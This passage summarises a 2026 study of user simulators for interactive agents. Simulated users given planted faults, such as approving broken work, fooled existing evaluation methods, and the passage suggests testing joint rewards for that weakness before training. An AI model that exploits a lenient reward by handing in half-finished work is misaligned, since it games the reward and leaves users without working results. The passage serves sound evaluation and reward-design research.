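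A designer may also struggle to tell a good simulated user from a bad one. In *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents*, Zhou, Hsu and colleagues (2026) gave simulated users ten faults, such as stopping too early, ignoring requirements or approving broken work. Three existing evaluation methods detected only five or six of these faults. Simulated users told to approve broken work even received better combined scores than unmodified ones.

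That fault matters for half-finished answers because a simulated user who approves them adds no replies or complaints. The researchers planted it deliberately, so the test does not show how often it occurs in practice. Their evaluation method detected all ten faults, partly by comparing how often simulated and real users approve work, ask for changes or stop. A designer could run the same kind of test on a joint reward before training by telling the simulated user to accept half a script and checking whether the reward goes up.
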